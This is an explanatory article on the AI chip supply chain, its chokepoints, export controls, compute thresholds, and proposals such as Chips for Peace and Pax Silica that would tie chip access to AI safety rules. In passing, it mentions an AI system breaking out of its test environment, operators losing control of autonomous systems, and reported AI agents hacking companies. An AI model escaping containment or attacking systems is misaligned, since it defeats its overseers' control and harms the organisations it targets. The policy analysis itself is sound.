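# Semiconductor chokepoints and international cooperation on AI safety

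## How AI chips are made and who controls each step

AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations in parallel, and companies use hundreds of thousands of them to train and run advanced AI systems. The processing power they supply is usually called compute. Making these chips requires firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany, and some of the raw materials come mainly from China. At several steps, only one to three firms in the world can do the work. A step with so few suppliers and no quick substitute is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off.

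No country or company controls the whole chip supply chain, but several can interrupt it. Chips have therefore become part of the debate over international AI safety agreements, which aim to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. Some people want to make access to chips conditional on safety rules. Others want the United States to secure a lead before it negotiates. A third group wants the United States and China to control chips jointly, and a fourth thinks that using chip supplies to coerce other countries makes cooperation harder. All four rely on claims about who supplies what and how soon a buyer could find another supplier.

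### From raw material to data centre

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B300, one of the leading models of 2025, starts as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. Silicon is plentiful, but other elements the industry needs are less so. Gallium and germanium go into power and optical parts, and rare earths go into the magnets of chipmaking machines. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, and has at times restricted their export. Japan is strong in chemicals, especially photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a machine prints the circuit. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical supply much of the world's advanced photoresist.

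Engineers also have to lay out the circuit, which on a chip of this class has more than 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. That is too many to place by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) software. Most of it comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business that operates largely from the United States.

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's 25.4%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google designs its TPU processors with the American firm Broadcom. Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with its Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI.

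Part of Nvidia's advantage has been CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, which makes switching to other chips expensive. That advantage is shrinking. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest, cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, put Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025. One developer told the bank that preparing its models to run on chips from AMD, another American designer, now took three days instead of the six to 12 months it had taken a year earlier, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is a single developer's account. Buyers who switch from Nvidia to AMD or Google also still depend on the same factory in Taiwan.

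Lithography puts the chip's design onto the silicon. A machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects it off one, onto a wafer coated with photoresist. The light hardens or softens the coating, a wash removes the soft parts, and a corrosive chemical etches the exposed surface. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* assigns chips down to the 7-nanometre generation to DUV immersion and those at 5 nanometres or below to EUV. These generation names no longer measure any particular part of the chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and its only competitor in DUV immersion is Nikon of Japan.

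Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the factories, or fabs, that use these machines. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI estimates that it does about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication. Its share of revenue across all contract chipmaking, which includes older and simpler chips, was lower but reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's annual share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The AI boom has therefore concentrated the business further, while several governments have been paying to spread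 it out.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on Nvidia's earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory is now the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI found that it rose from 52% of component spending at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor itself stayed near 13–14%.

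Three companies make HBM at scale. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to the market researcher Counterpoint (서, *삼성전자, HBM 점유율 33%로 '껑충'…SK하이닉스와 격차 좁혔다*). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*), though it inferred these numbers from regional export statistics.

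TSMC then joins the memory and processor using an advanced packaging process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). CoWoS places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC fabricates the processor roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packages it roughly eight weeks before shipment.

Memory and packaging constrain AI companies more than fabrication does. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. (Epoch's later account of the data puts the CoWoS share at 80–85%.) An AI company that runs short of processors can outbid a phone maker for space in the fab, but one that runs short of memory or packaging has to wait until somebody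 builds more capacity. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and the shortage moved to memory. All three memory makers have in effect sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to go in them.

Finished chips go into data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed as a given set of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation, by Epoch AI's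 best guess. Regulating large training runs will therefore involve cloud companies as well as the developers.

| Step | Main firms | Country | Market share | Time needed to replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Chinese refiners | China | Nearly all refined gallium, most refined rare earths | Years, for new refineries |
| Chemicals | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan | Much of the advanced photoresist | Months to years, since fabs must test each new chemical |
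| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA is German-owned) | Most of the market | Years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | United States | 62.5% and 25.4% of AI computing power shipped, April–June 2026 (Hindustan Times) | Days to months to move software to a rival's chip; years to design a new one |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% (Dylan) | A decade or more |
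| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of advanced chips (Epoch AI); 72.5% of all contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 (The Tribune) | Years, at comparable volume |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (서) | 2028 or later, when the main new fabs open |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all CoWoS (Epoch AI) | Two years or more |
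| Cloud operation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Months, if other operators can get chips |

The last column is much rougher than the market shares. Only the entries for chip design and memory rest on published statements. The chip design entry draws on the developer's experience with AMD. For memory, ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's research director expects the main new fabs to start production only in 2028. The other entries are estimates based on how long the present suppliers took to build what they have. They also assume a buyer with money and access to everything else in the chain. China, which is now building its own chain, does not have that access.

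### What makes a step a chokepoint

Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, sets three tests for a chokepoint: the product must have few substitutes, the business must be hard to enter, and the product must be hard to innovate around. A large market share alone is not enough. When a product meets all three tests, buyers cannot cut their purchases by much, whatever happens to price or supply.

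ASML passes all three tests. No other firm sells an EUV machine, so buyers have no direct substitute. The barriers to entry are high. Estimates of what it cost to develop the technology run to tens of billions of dollars, and a new entrant would also need practical expertise. ASML sends its engineers out with its machines, and some of what they know, such as how to replace the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, comes only with practice. Researchers have also tried to avoid the need for EUV. Canon has worked for years on nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the circuit onto the wafer instead of printing it with light. The stamps carry such fine detail that they wear out, and analysts do not expect the method to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips.

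Other steps are less clearly chokepoints. Nvidia's chips seem easier to replace than they were a year ago. In memory, Samsung more than doubled its share within a year, which shows that customers can switch makers, at least when the makers have supply left to sell. But SK Hynix and Samsung, which together take about five-sixths of HBM revenue, are both South Korean. The South Korean government could restrict both, giving it a chokepoint that neither company holds alone. Cloud operation is similar, with five competing owners all under American jurisdiction. Whether these steps count as chokepoints therefore depends on whether the power in question is a firm's or a government's.

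ASML also shows that a company holding a chokepoint may have little freedom, because it depends on its own suppliers. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, which turn into plasma. The latest models do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML. The laser comes from Trumpf, a German company, and the light source, which has more than 450,000 components, comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors that only Zeiss, another German company, can make. One mirror has more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick, and takes months to produce. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and TrendForce judges that ASML's operations would stop completely without that subsidiary. ASML has 5,100 suppliers in total, according to its *2025 Annual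 Report*.

ASML also depends legally on the United States. American national laboratories and companies did much of the early research on EUV, and ASML makes its machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its inspection tools come from a subsidiary in San Jose, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The ordinary chips inside the machines also come from American designers using American software.

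Each of these governments could disrupt the production of AI chips, but doing so would hurt its own country. If Germany withheld mirrors, ASML could not finish new machines, although those already in TSMC's fabs would keep printing chips as long as spare parts and service lasted. The Netherlands could withhold both machines and service. South Korea could withhold most of the memory, and Taiwan could halt processors and packaging, which would stop shipments within months. The United States could restrict nearly every step through its software, parts and patents. None of them could produce a B300 alone, including the United States, which designs the chip but relies on Taiwan to fabricate and package it.

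### How states turn supply into pressure

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the general pattern in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because using the same hub as everyone else is cheap and convenient. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main examples came from finance and the internet. In 2012, for instance, the payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after pressure from Washington and a European Union decision. Chips fit the description well, but their hubs are factories in several countries, and no single state has authority over all of them. Leverage, the ability to change another party's decision by offering or withholding something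 it needs, can exist before anyone uses it, since a buyer that fears a cut-off may already behave differently. The buyer may also start looking for another supplier, so the threat tends to weaken over time.

Countries usually shut others out through export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes four American kinds. List-based controls cover named products, such as chips above a certain performance. End-user controls cover named customers, mainly through the Entity List, which includes Huawei. End-use controls cover goods that would otherwise need no licence, if the buyer will use them for a particular purpose, such as making advanced chips. Services controls restrict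 the help that people and firms can give. Since October 2022, American citizens and firms have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even where no American product is involved. The Department of Commerce decides on the licences and can tighten the rules quickly, but companies sometimes learn of changes in advance. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in a single month before new limits on memory took effect in December 2024.

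Ordinary export controls cover what leaves a country's own territory, so they would be of limited use to the United States when the fabs are in Taiwan and the lithography machines come from the Netherlands. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) lets the United States apply its export rules to products that foreign factories make with American technology or software, and require a licence before the factories send them to certain customers or countries. Washington applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip on earth. American officials also had the option of using the rule when they pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's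 sales to China.

US allies have no real equivalent to Washington's power to control goods made in third countries. Most of their export laws grew out of treaties and arrangements against the spread of weapons, especially the Wassenaar Arrangement, where every member, including Russia, must agree before a product is added to the control list. That can take three years. Allies can also act on their own, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 when they restricted chipmaking equipment under national law, but those powers don't extend to factories in third countries. China's recent laws do, at least on paper, allow controls outside its territory, and they also provide for a list of restricted foreign customers. CSIS regards several of them as copies of American powers.

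### Why regulators look to compute

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Researchers had been proposing to regulate AI through compute for several years before Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues brought the arguments together in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave four reasons for focusing on compute. Regulators can detect it, because large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Governments can withhold it, because a chip is a physical object that only one party can possess at a time. They can also count it, and very few companies make the chips. Data and algorithms have almost none of these properties. For example, a researcher can email a training method to someone else and still have it.

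Counting matters because it lets a rule have a definite limit, known as a compute threshold: the amount of compute above which the rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that speed they actually reach, times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do about 2×10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at 40% of their peak, the total comes to

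10^4 × (2×10^15) × 0.4 × (2.6×10^6) ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP.

An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds can work out the most training anyone could have done there in a month, without seeing the data or the code.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects some figures on how far this works today. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly enough power for the 10,000 chips in the example. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (Epoch AI's own total of about 20 million is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may differ.) About 1.1 million more were in China, without a named owner, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify. It is harder to find out where the chips are than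 who owns them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips, although it was not meant to be complete.

New chips would be easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each one from fabrication through packaging to installation, because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers to watch. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not whether the companies or their governments would agree.

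A compute threshold that catches every dangerous system today may miss some later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. The facilities to look for will also be smaller. Governments can withhold physical chips, but that doesn't stop a customer in one country from using chips in another country's data centre over a network, without importing anything.

### Light and heavy agreements

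How much these chokepoints matter depends on what states want to agree on. Under a light agreement on AI safety, governments share information or work together on limited tasks. They might warn one another of serious incidents, such as an AI system breaking out of its test environment, or run the same safety tests and compare results. A heavy agreement restricts what the parties may build, for example by capping the compute in a training run or pausing the largest runs. Some proposals fall in between, such as a duty to report every training run above a threshold.

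A light agreement, such as one to share warnings about AI incidents, can work without anyone counting chips. If a government fails to pass on a warning, the others lose useful information, but taking part has not required them to limit their own AI programmes. Two governments could set up an incident hotline even while one was denying chips to the other. Chips can still affect such talks, because one government may offer them in return for cooperation, or another may refuse to negotiate because of a grievance over them.

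Under a heavy agreement, a state that stops training while its rival secretly continues could fall behind in a technology that both consider vital to their security. Each side will therefore want verification, meaning checks that do not depend on trust. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: making sure that monitored chips are not used to break the rules, making sure that all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips, whether or not anyone also uses them as a bargaining tool. The second job would require access to TSMC's fabs and packaging plants and to the memory makers' production records, which Washington and Beijing could not arrange without Taiwan and South Korea.

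## The case for tying chip access to safety rules

If one government regulates AI strictly on its own, developers can move to a country with looser rules, and a dangerous system built there could still do harm at home. Every government therefore has some reason to keep its rules weak. The states that supply chips could change this by agreeing to sell only to countries that adopt safety rules. A country that loosened its rules to attract AI companies would then have no chips to offer them.

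The plan could start with few participants, because the governments that host the main suppliers could together block sales to a buyer. Their export controls already provide much of the legal framework they would need. Countries also have to keep buying, because AI chips improve so quickly that a stockpile goes out of date within a few years. Unlike an outright ban, the plan lets a refused country get chips by changing its safety rules.

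### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group whose members commit to regulating AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two efforts.

The domestic rules would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and would aim only to prevent catastrophes, such as someone engineering a pathogen with a model's help or operators losing control of an autonomous system. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Models without such capabilities would fall outside the agreement, and each state could decide how to treat them. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that supply large amounts of compute, so the rules would barely affect most AI firms.

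The countries that gain most from AI would also share the gains, especially with members in the Global South. They might offer subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to decide which benefits would attract them, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. A recipient could take the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then leave the group. Giving access to a model over a network is less risky, because the provider can switch it off.

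To keep outsiders from undercutting this arrangement, members would restrict exports of chips and of the machines that make them. They might extend the restrictions to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. They would also protect those weights from theft. O'Keefe compares the group's early form to COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War, but the group would have procedures to stop powerful members from acting alone.

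The commitments work together. The benefits compensate members for the limits the rules place on them, and the export restrictions stop non-members from building the systems that members have agreed not to build. Without the restrictions, a state could ignore the rules without penalty. The benefits are also needed because an excluded state would otherwise have no reason to change its behavior.

O'Keefe proposes a central body that would set standards for member states to write into national law, because states are unlikely to let a world regulator direct their AI industries. The body's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also review one another, as members do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A state that broke the standards could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software.

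### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more detailed plan for chips, with two institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop safety standards and monitor whether states meet them. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the standards. The agreement would develop in four phases.

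Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its transfers in a registry, from the fab to the data centre to the chip's destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough for a first version of the registry.

Phase two adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip turns up where it should not be, the last holder on record must answer for it, so every company has a reason to check its customers. Auditors would also visit factories, sellers and data centres at random. They would not have to check every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many that random visits would probably reveal evidence of a diversion.

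In phase three, manufacturers would build security features into the chips, such as a way to confirm a chip's location or a component that slows the chip down unless it keeps receiving a signed permission. Belfield puts this phase after the registry and the audits because the features still need research and must not make the chips much slower or more expensive.

Members would make chip access depend on AI safety only in phase four. Until then, the system would help enforce existing export controls. Governments could therefore start tracking chips just to stop smuggling, and decide about a safety agreement later. That makes the plan easier to begin, but governments could also complete the first three phases and never attach a safety condition.

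The agreement would cover few goods and would not affect phones or laptops. Belfield puts advanced AI chips at less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, although these figures predate much of the AI boom.

Belfield also lists the drawbacks. Excluded states would have more reason to smuggle chips, build their own, and look for training methods that need less compute. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent new conditions, and China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that export controls already create most of these pressures, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. This reply is fair as long as the controls stay in place and work, since a country that can already buy the chips gains nothing from a promise to sell them.

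### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Both proposals borrow from nuclear history. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed spreading the civilian uses of nuclear technology while limiting the military ones. The IAEA followed in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty about a decade later. Article III of the treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement applies the same rule to chips.

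The nuclear comparison holds best on the supply side. Enriched uranium, like advanced chips, is hard to make and requires large facilities that outsiders can detect, but its supply is less concentrated. According to Belfield, each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, more than many steps in the chip chain have. Uranium also stays usable, whereas a chip loses its competitive value within a few years. Because old chips still work, withholding new ones can keep a country away from the frontier but does less to stop it from reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability as training methods improve.

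The comparison is much weaker on how people use the two goods. AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, which O'Keefe calls the most glaring difference. Banks, hospitals and scientists want the same chips as a developer that is training a dangerous model. Finding 10,000 Nvidia chips therefore doesn't indicate a serious problem in the way that finding undeclared weapons-grade uranium does, because the chips may belong to an ordinary data centre. Companies also sell millions of chips a year, and a government that blocks a sale costs its own firms money.

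The countries that supply chips include the United States, whose companies train most of the leading AI models. An agreement that checked only the countries that buy chips from these suppliers would therefore miss the training runs that matter most. It would also invite a criticism long made of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it is unfair for five states to keep their nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire any.

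Nuclear inspections also took a long time to develop. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency's founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would not have a model agreement until 2040. Industry may resist as well. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI developers have similar secrets to protect.

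### When a state would join

A state gains by joining when

A + B − C > O,

where A is the value of the chips it can buy as a member, B is its share of the benefits, C is what the safety rules cost it, and O is the value of what it can get outside. Outside supply includes chips made at home, smuggled chips, and chips rented over a network from a country that ignores the rules.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state values having all the chips it needs at 100, the shared benefits at 10, and the burden of following the rules at 40. Membership is then worth 70 to it. Suppose also that the value of outside supply is proportional to the share of the state's need it covers.

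| Share of need available outside | Value outside | Value of membership | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 70 | Joins, with a gain of 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | Joins, with a gain of 20 |
| 80% | 80 | 70 | Stays out, since joining would cost it 10 |

The decision changes at 70%. To win over the state with 80%, the coalition would have to raise the benefits from 10 to over 20, or ease the rules until they cost less than 30.

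In reality, half the chips may not bring half the value. They may bring more, because a state would probably put its first chips to the most valuable uses. If half the chips it needs brought 75% of the value, even the state in the middle row would stay out. A state that wants to lead the world in AI may get less than half the value, because even 80% of the compute it needs could leave it in second place.

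The cost of the rules varies even more. A country with no frontier developers has little to regulate, so it might join for a modest reward. A government that considers AI vital to its survival might put the cost above 110 and refuse even with no outside supply. The easiest states to recruit would therefore be those whose AI programmes need the least regulating. Recruiting them would still be useful, because it would stop them from becoming what Belfield calls "compute havens", which use weak rules to attract AI companies just as tax havens use low taxes to attract money.

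Members can offer chips as a reward for joining because they can refuse them to countries that stay out. Greater safety is the purpose of the agreement, but it is not in the formula because a country is safer when others follow the rules, whether or not it joins.

O also rises as threatened buyers develop other sources of chips. O'Keefe accepts that if China builds its own chip industry, Chips for Peace would be much weaker unless China were a member. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student's commentary in JOLT Digest, suggests inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, instead favours a coalition of democracies that first secures a lead. On the formula alone, the commentary has the better argument, because it is best to make an offer while the other side still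 has few alternatives.

### The coalition that exists

Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains, is the nearest thing to a coalition of supplier states. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

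Pax Silica's founding text comes close to an access clause (Lithuanian government, *Pax Silica Declaration*). Members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and will cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not define a trusted partner. Members could in theory define it as a country with adequate AI safety rules, but so far they have moved in the other direction. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement in favour of "pro-innovation regulation" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

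On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The State Department's announcement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. According to the American broadcaster VOA (2026), they also called for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and they intend to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

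The State Department proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The last could take up AI safety, but the declaration's security language is mostly about protecting technology from theft, attack and foreign control. Neither the State Department's announcement nor VOA's account describes a clause making chip access depend on AI safety rules.

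Two essential suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, are not among the ten. The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 without signing (KBS World, *Pax Silica*). It joined in June 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*), and the European Commission signed for the EU the same week. Helberg expected both, along with Germany and Sweden, to sign the San Francisco Declaration in the week after the ceremony (Anews, 2026, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*). By early December, no report appeared to confirm that they had. Taiwan agreed in January 2026 to "endorse the principles" of Pax Silica, but its joint statement with Washington left open whether it would sign (Focus Taiwan). It takes part as an observer.

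Nine countries and nine companies made separate safety commitments on 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco ceremony, when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, and better reporting of serious incidents. The developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, also promised to have ways to shut down their models, even during training. The declaration does not make chip supplies depend on these promises.

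| Supplier | What it could withhold | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, cloud services | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Taiwan | Fabrication, advanced packaging | Endorsed its principles | Not signed | Not signed |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Signed | Expected, not confirmed | Signed |
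| South Korea | Memory | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Japan | Photoresist, chipmaking machines | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | Signed | Expected, not confirmed | Not signed |

Japan is the only supplier in the table that has signed all three. Pax Silica includes most of the suppliers that a conditional coalition would need, and the Paris group has an outline of the safety rules, but no agreement connects the two. The United States may not want to connect them. At a Pax Silica signing, Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Central Chronicle, *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*). Refusing chips to countries with weak safety rules would use their dependency as pressure, even if for a good cause. Beijing already objects to Pax Silica as a closed group.

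### Whether the United States would bind itself

Chips for Peace would require the United States to hold its own developers to the standards it asked of other countries, and it has shown little sign of wanting to. In late 2026, Congress was still debating what a federal AI law should contain. Some American states have frontier safety laws, and the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls recent cases of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot". But a state legislature cannot make an international commitment for the whole country. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part only at working level in a multilateral AI dialogue in 2026, and that its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

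O'Keefe foresaw part of this problem. The plan works best when private companies develop AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government may go easy on its leading companies for national security reasons, and it may find its own AI projects even harder to regulate. Expulsion would also be a weak threat against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off American companies, but Taiwan in particular depends on American military support.

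Washington can restrict a developer quickly. The National reported that in June 2026 the Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. This is a discouraging precedent for a country considering membership, because access to American models is one of the benefits that Chips for Peace would share. Suppose the state in the earlier example, which can get half of its chips elsewhere, gives up those other sources after joining, and there is a one-in-five chance that Washington then cuts it off completely. The expected value of membership falls from 70 to 48 (0.8 × 110 − 40), which is less than the 50 it could have had outside. The United States would therefore have to limit its own freedom to withdraw the chips and the benefits, as well as regulate its developers.

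The United States might agree to the rules because they would cover only the most dangerous systems and would prevent foreign competitors from gaining an advantage by ignoring them. Three of the companies that would bear much of the cost, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, accepted similar duties in Paris. American export controls also work much better with Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese help, which these allies could offer in return for an American safety law. So far, the Dutch have bargained over ASML's business in China instead. When their trade minister went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, he also lobbied against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States restrict ASML's sales and servicing of DUV machines in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

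## The case for keeping a lead, by withholding chips or selling them

Offering chips in return for safety rules makes sense only if the suppliers want the rules more than an advantage for themselves. Many people in Washington put the advantage first. They think the United States and its allies should be well ahead of China in AI before they negotiate over safety, and some see no need for an agreement. They disagree about whether withholding chips from China protects a lead better than selling China some.

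Sam Winter-Levy described three strategies in an early paper on the debate for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and researchers. Under what he calls a strategy of control, the United States would share advanced chips, large data centres and model weights only with close allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Under a strategy of diffusion, American companies would sell as widely and quickly as they could, so that other countries came to rely on American technology. Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would trade access for concessions, one country at a time. O'Keefe's plan for tying chips to safety rules is a form of leverage, though the United States could instead ask for a vote at the United Nations or a break with Huawei.

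Winter-Levy was writing mostly about countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which want American chips and also do business with China. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), the Biden administration tried in its last days to combine control, promotion of American products and leverage in one complex regulation, the AI diffusion rule. People now make much the same arguments about sales to China itself.

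The choice of strategy often depends on how fast people expect AI to change the world. Supporters of control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a short delay to a rival valuable, while supporters of diffusion tend to expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, so that the countries that use it best gain the most, whoever invents it. Another argument for control is that the United States and China already have reasons to cut corners as they race, and each further country at the frontier would leave everyone less time for safety testing.

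### Withholding chips to get further ahead

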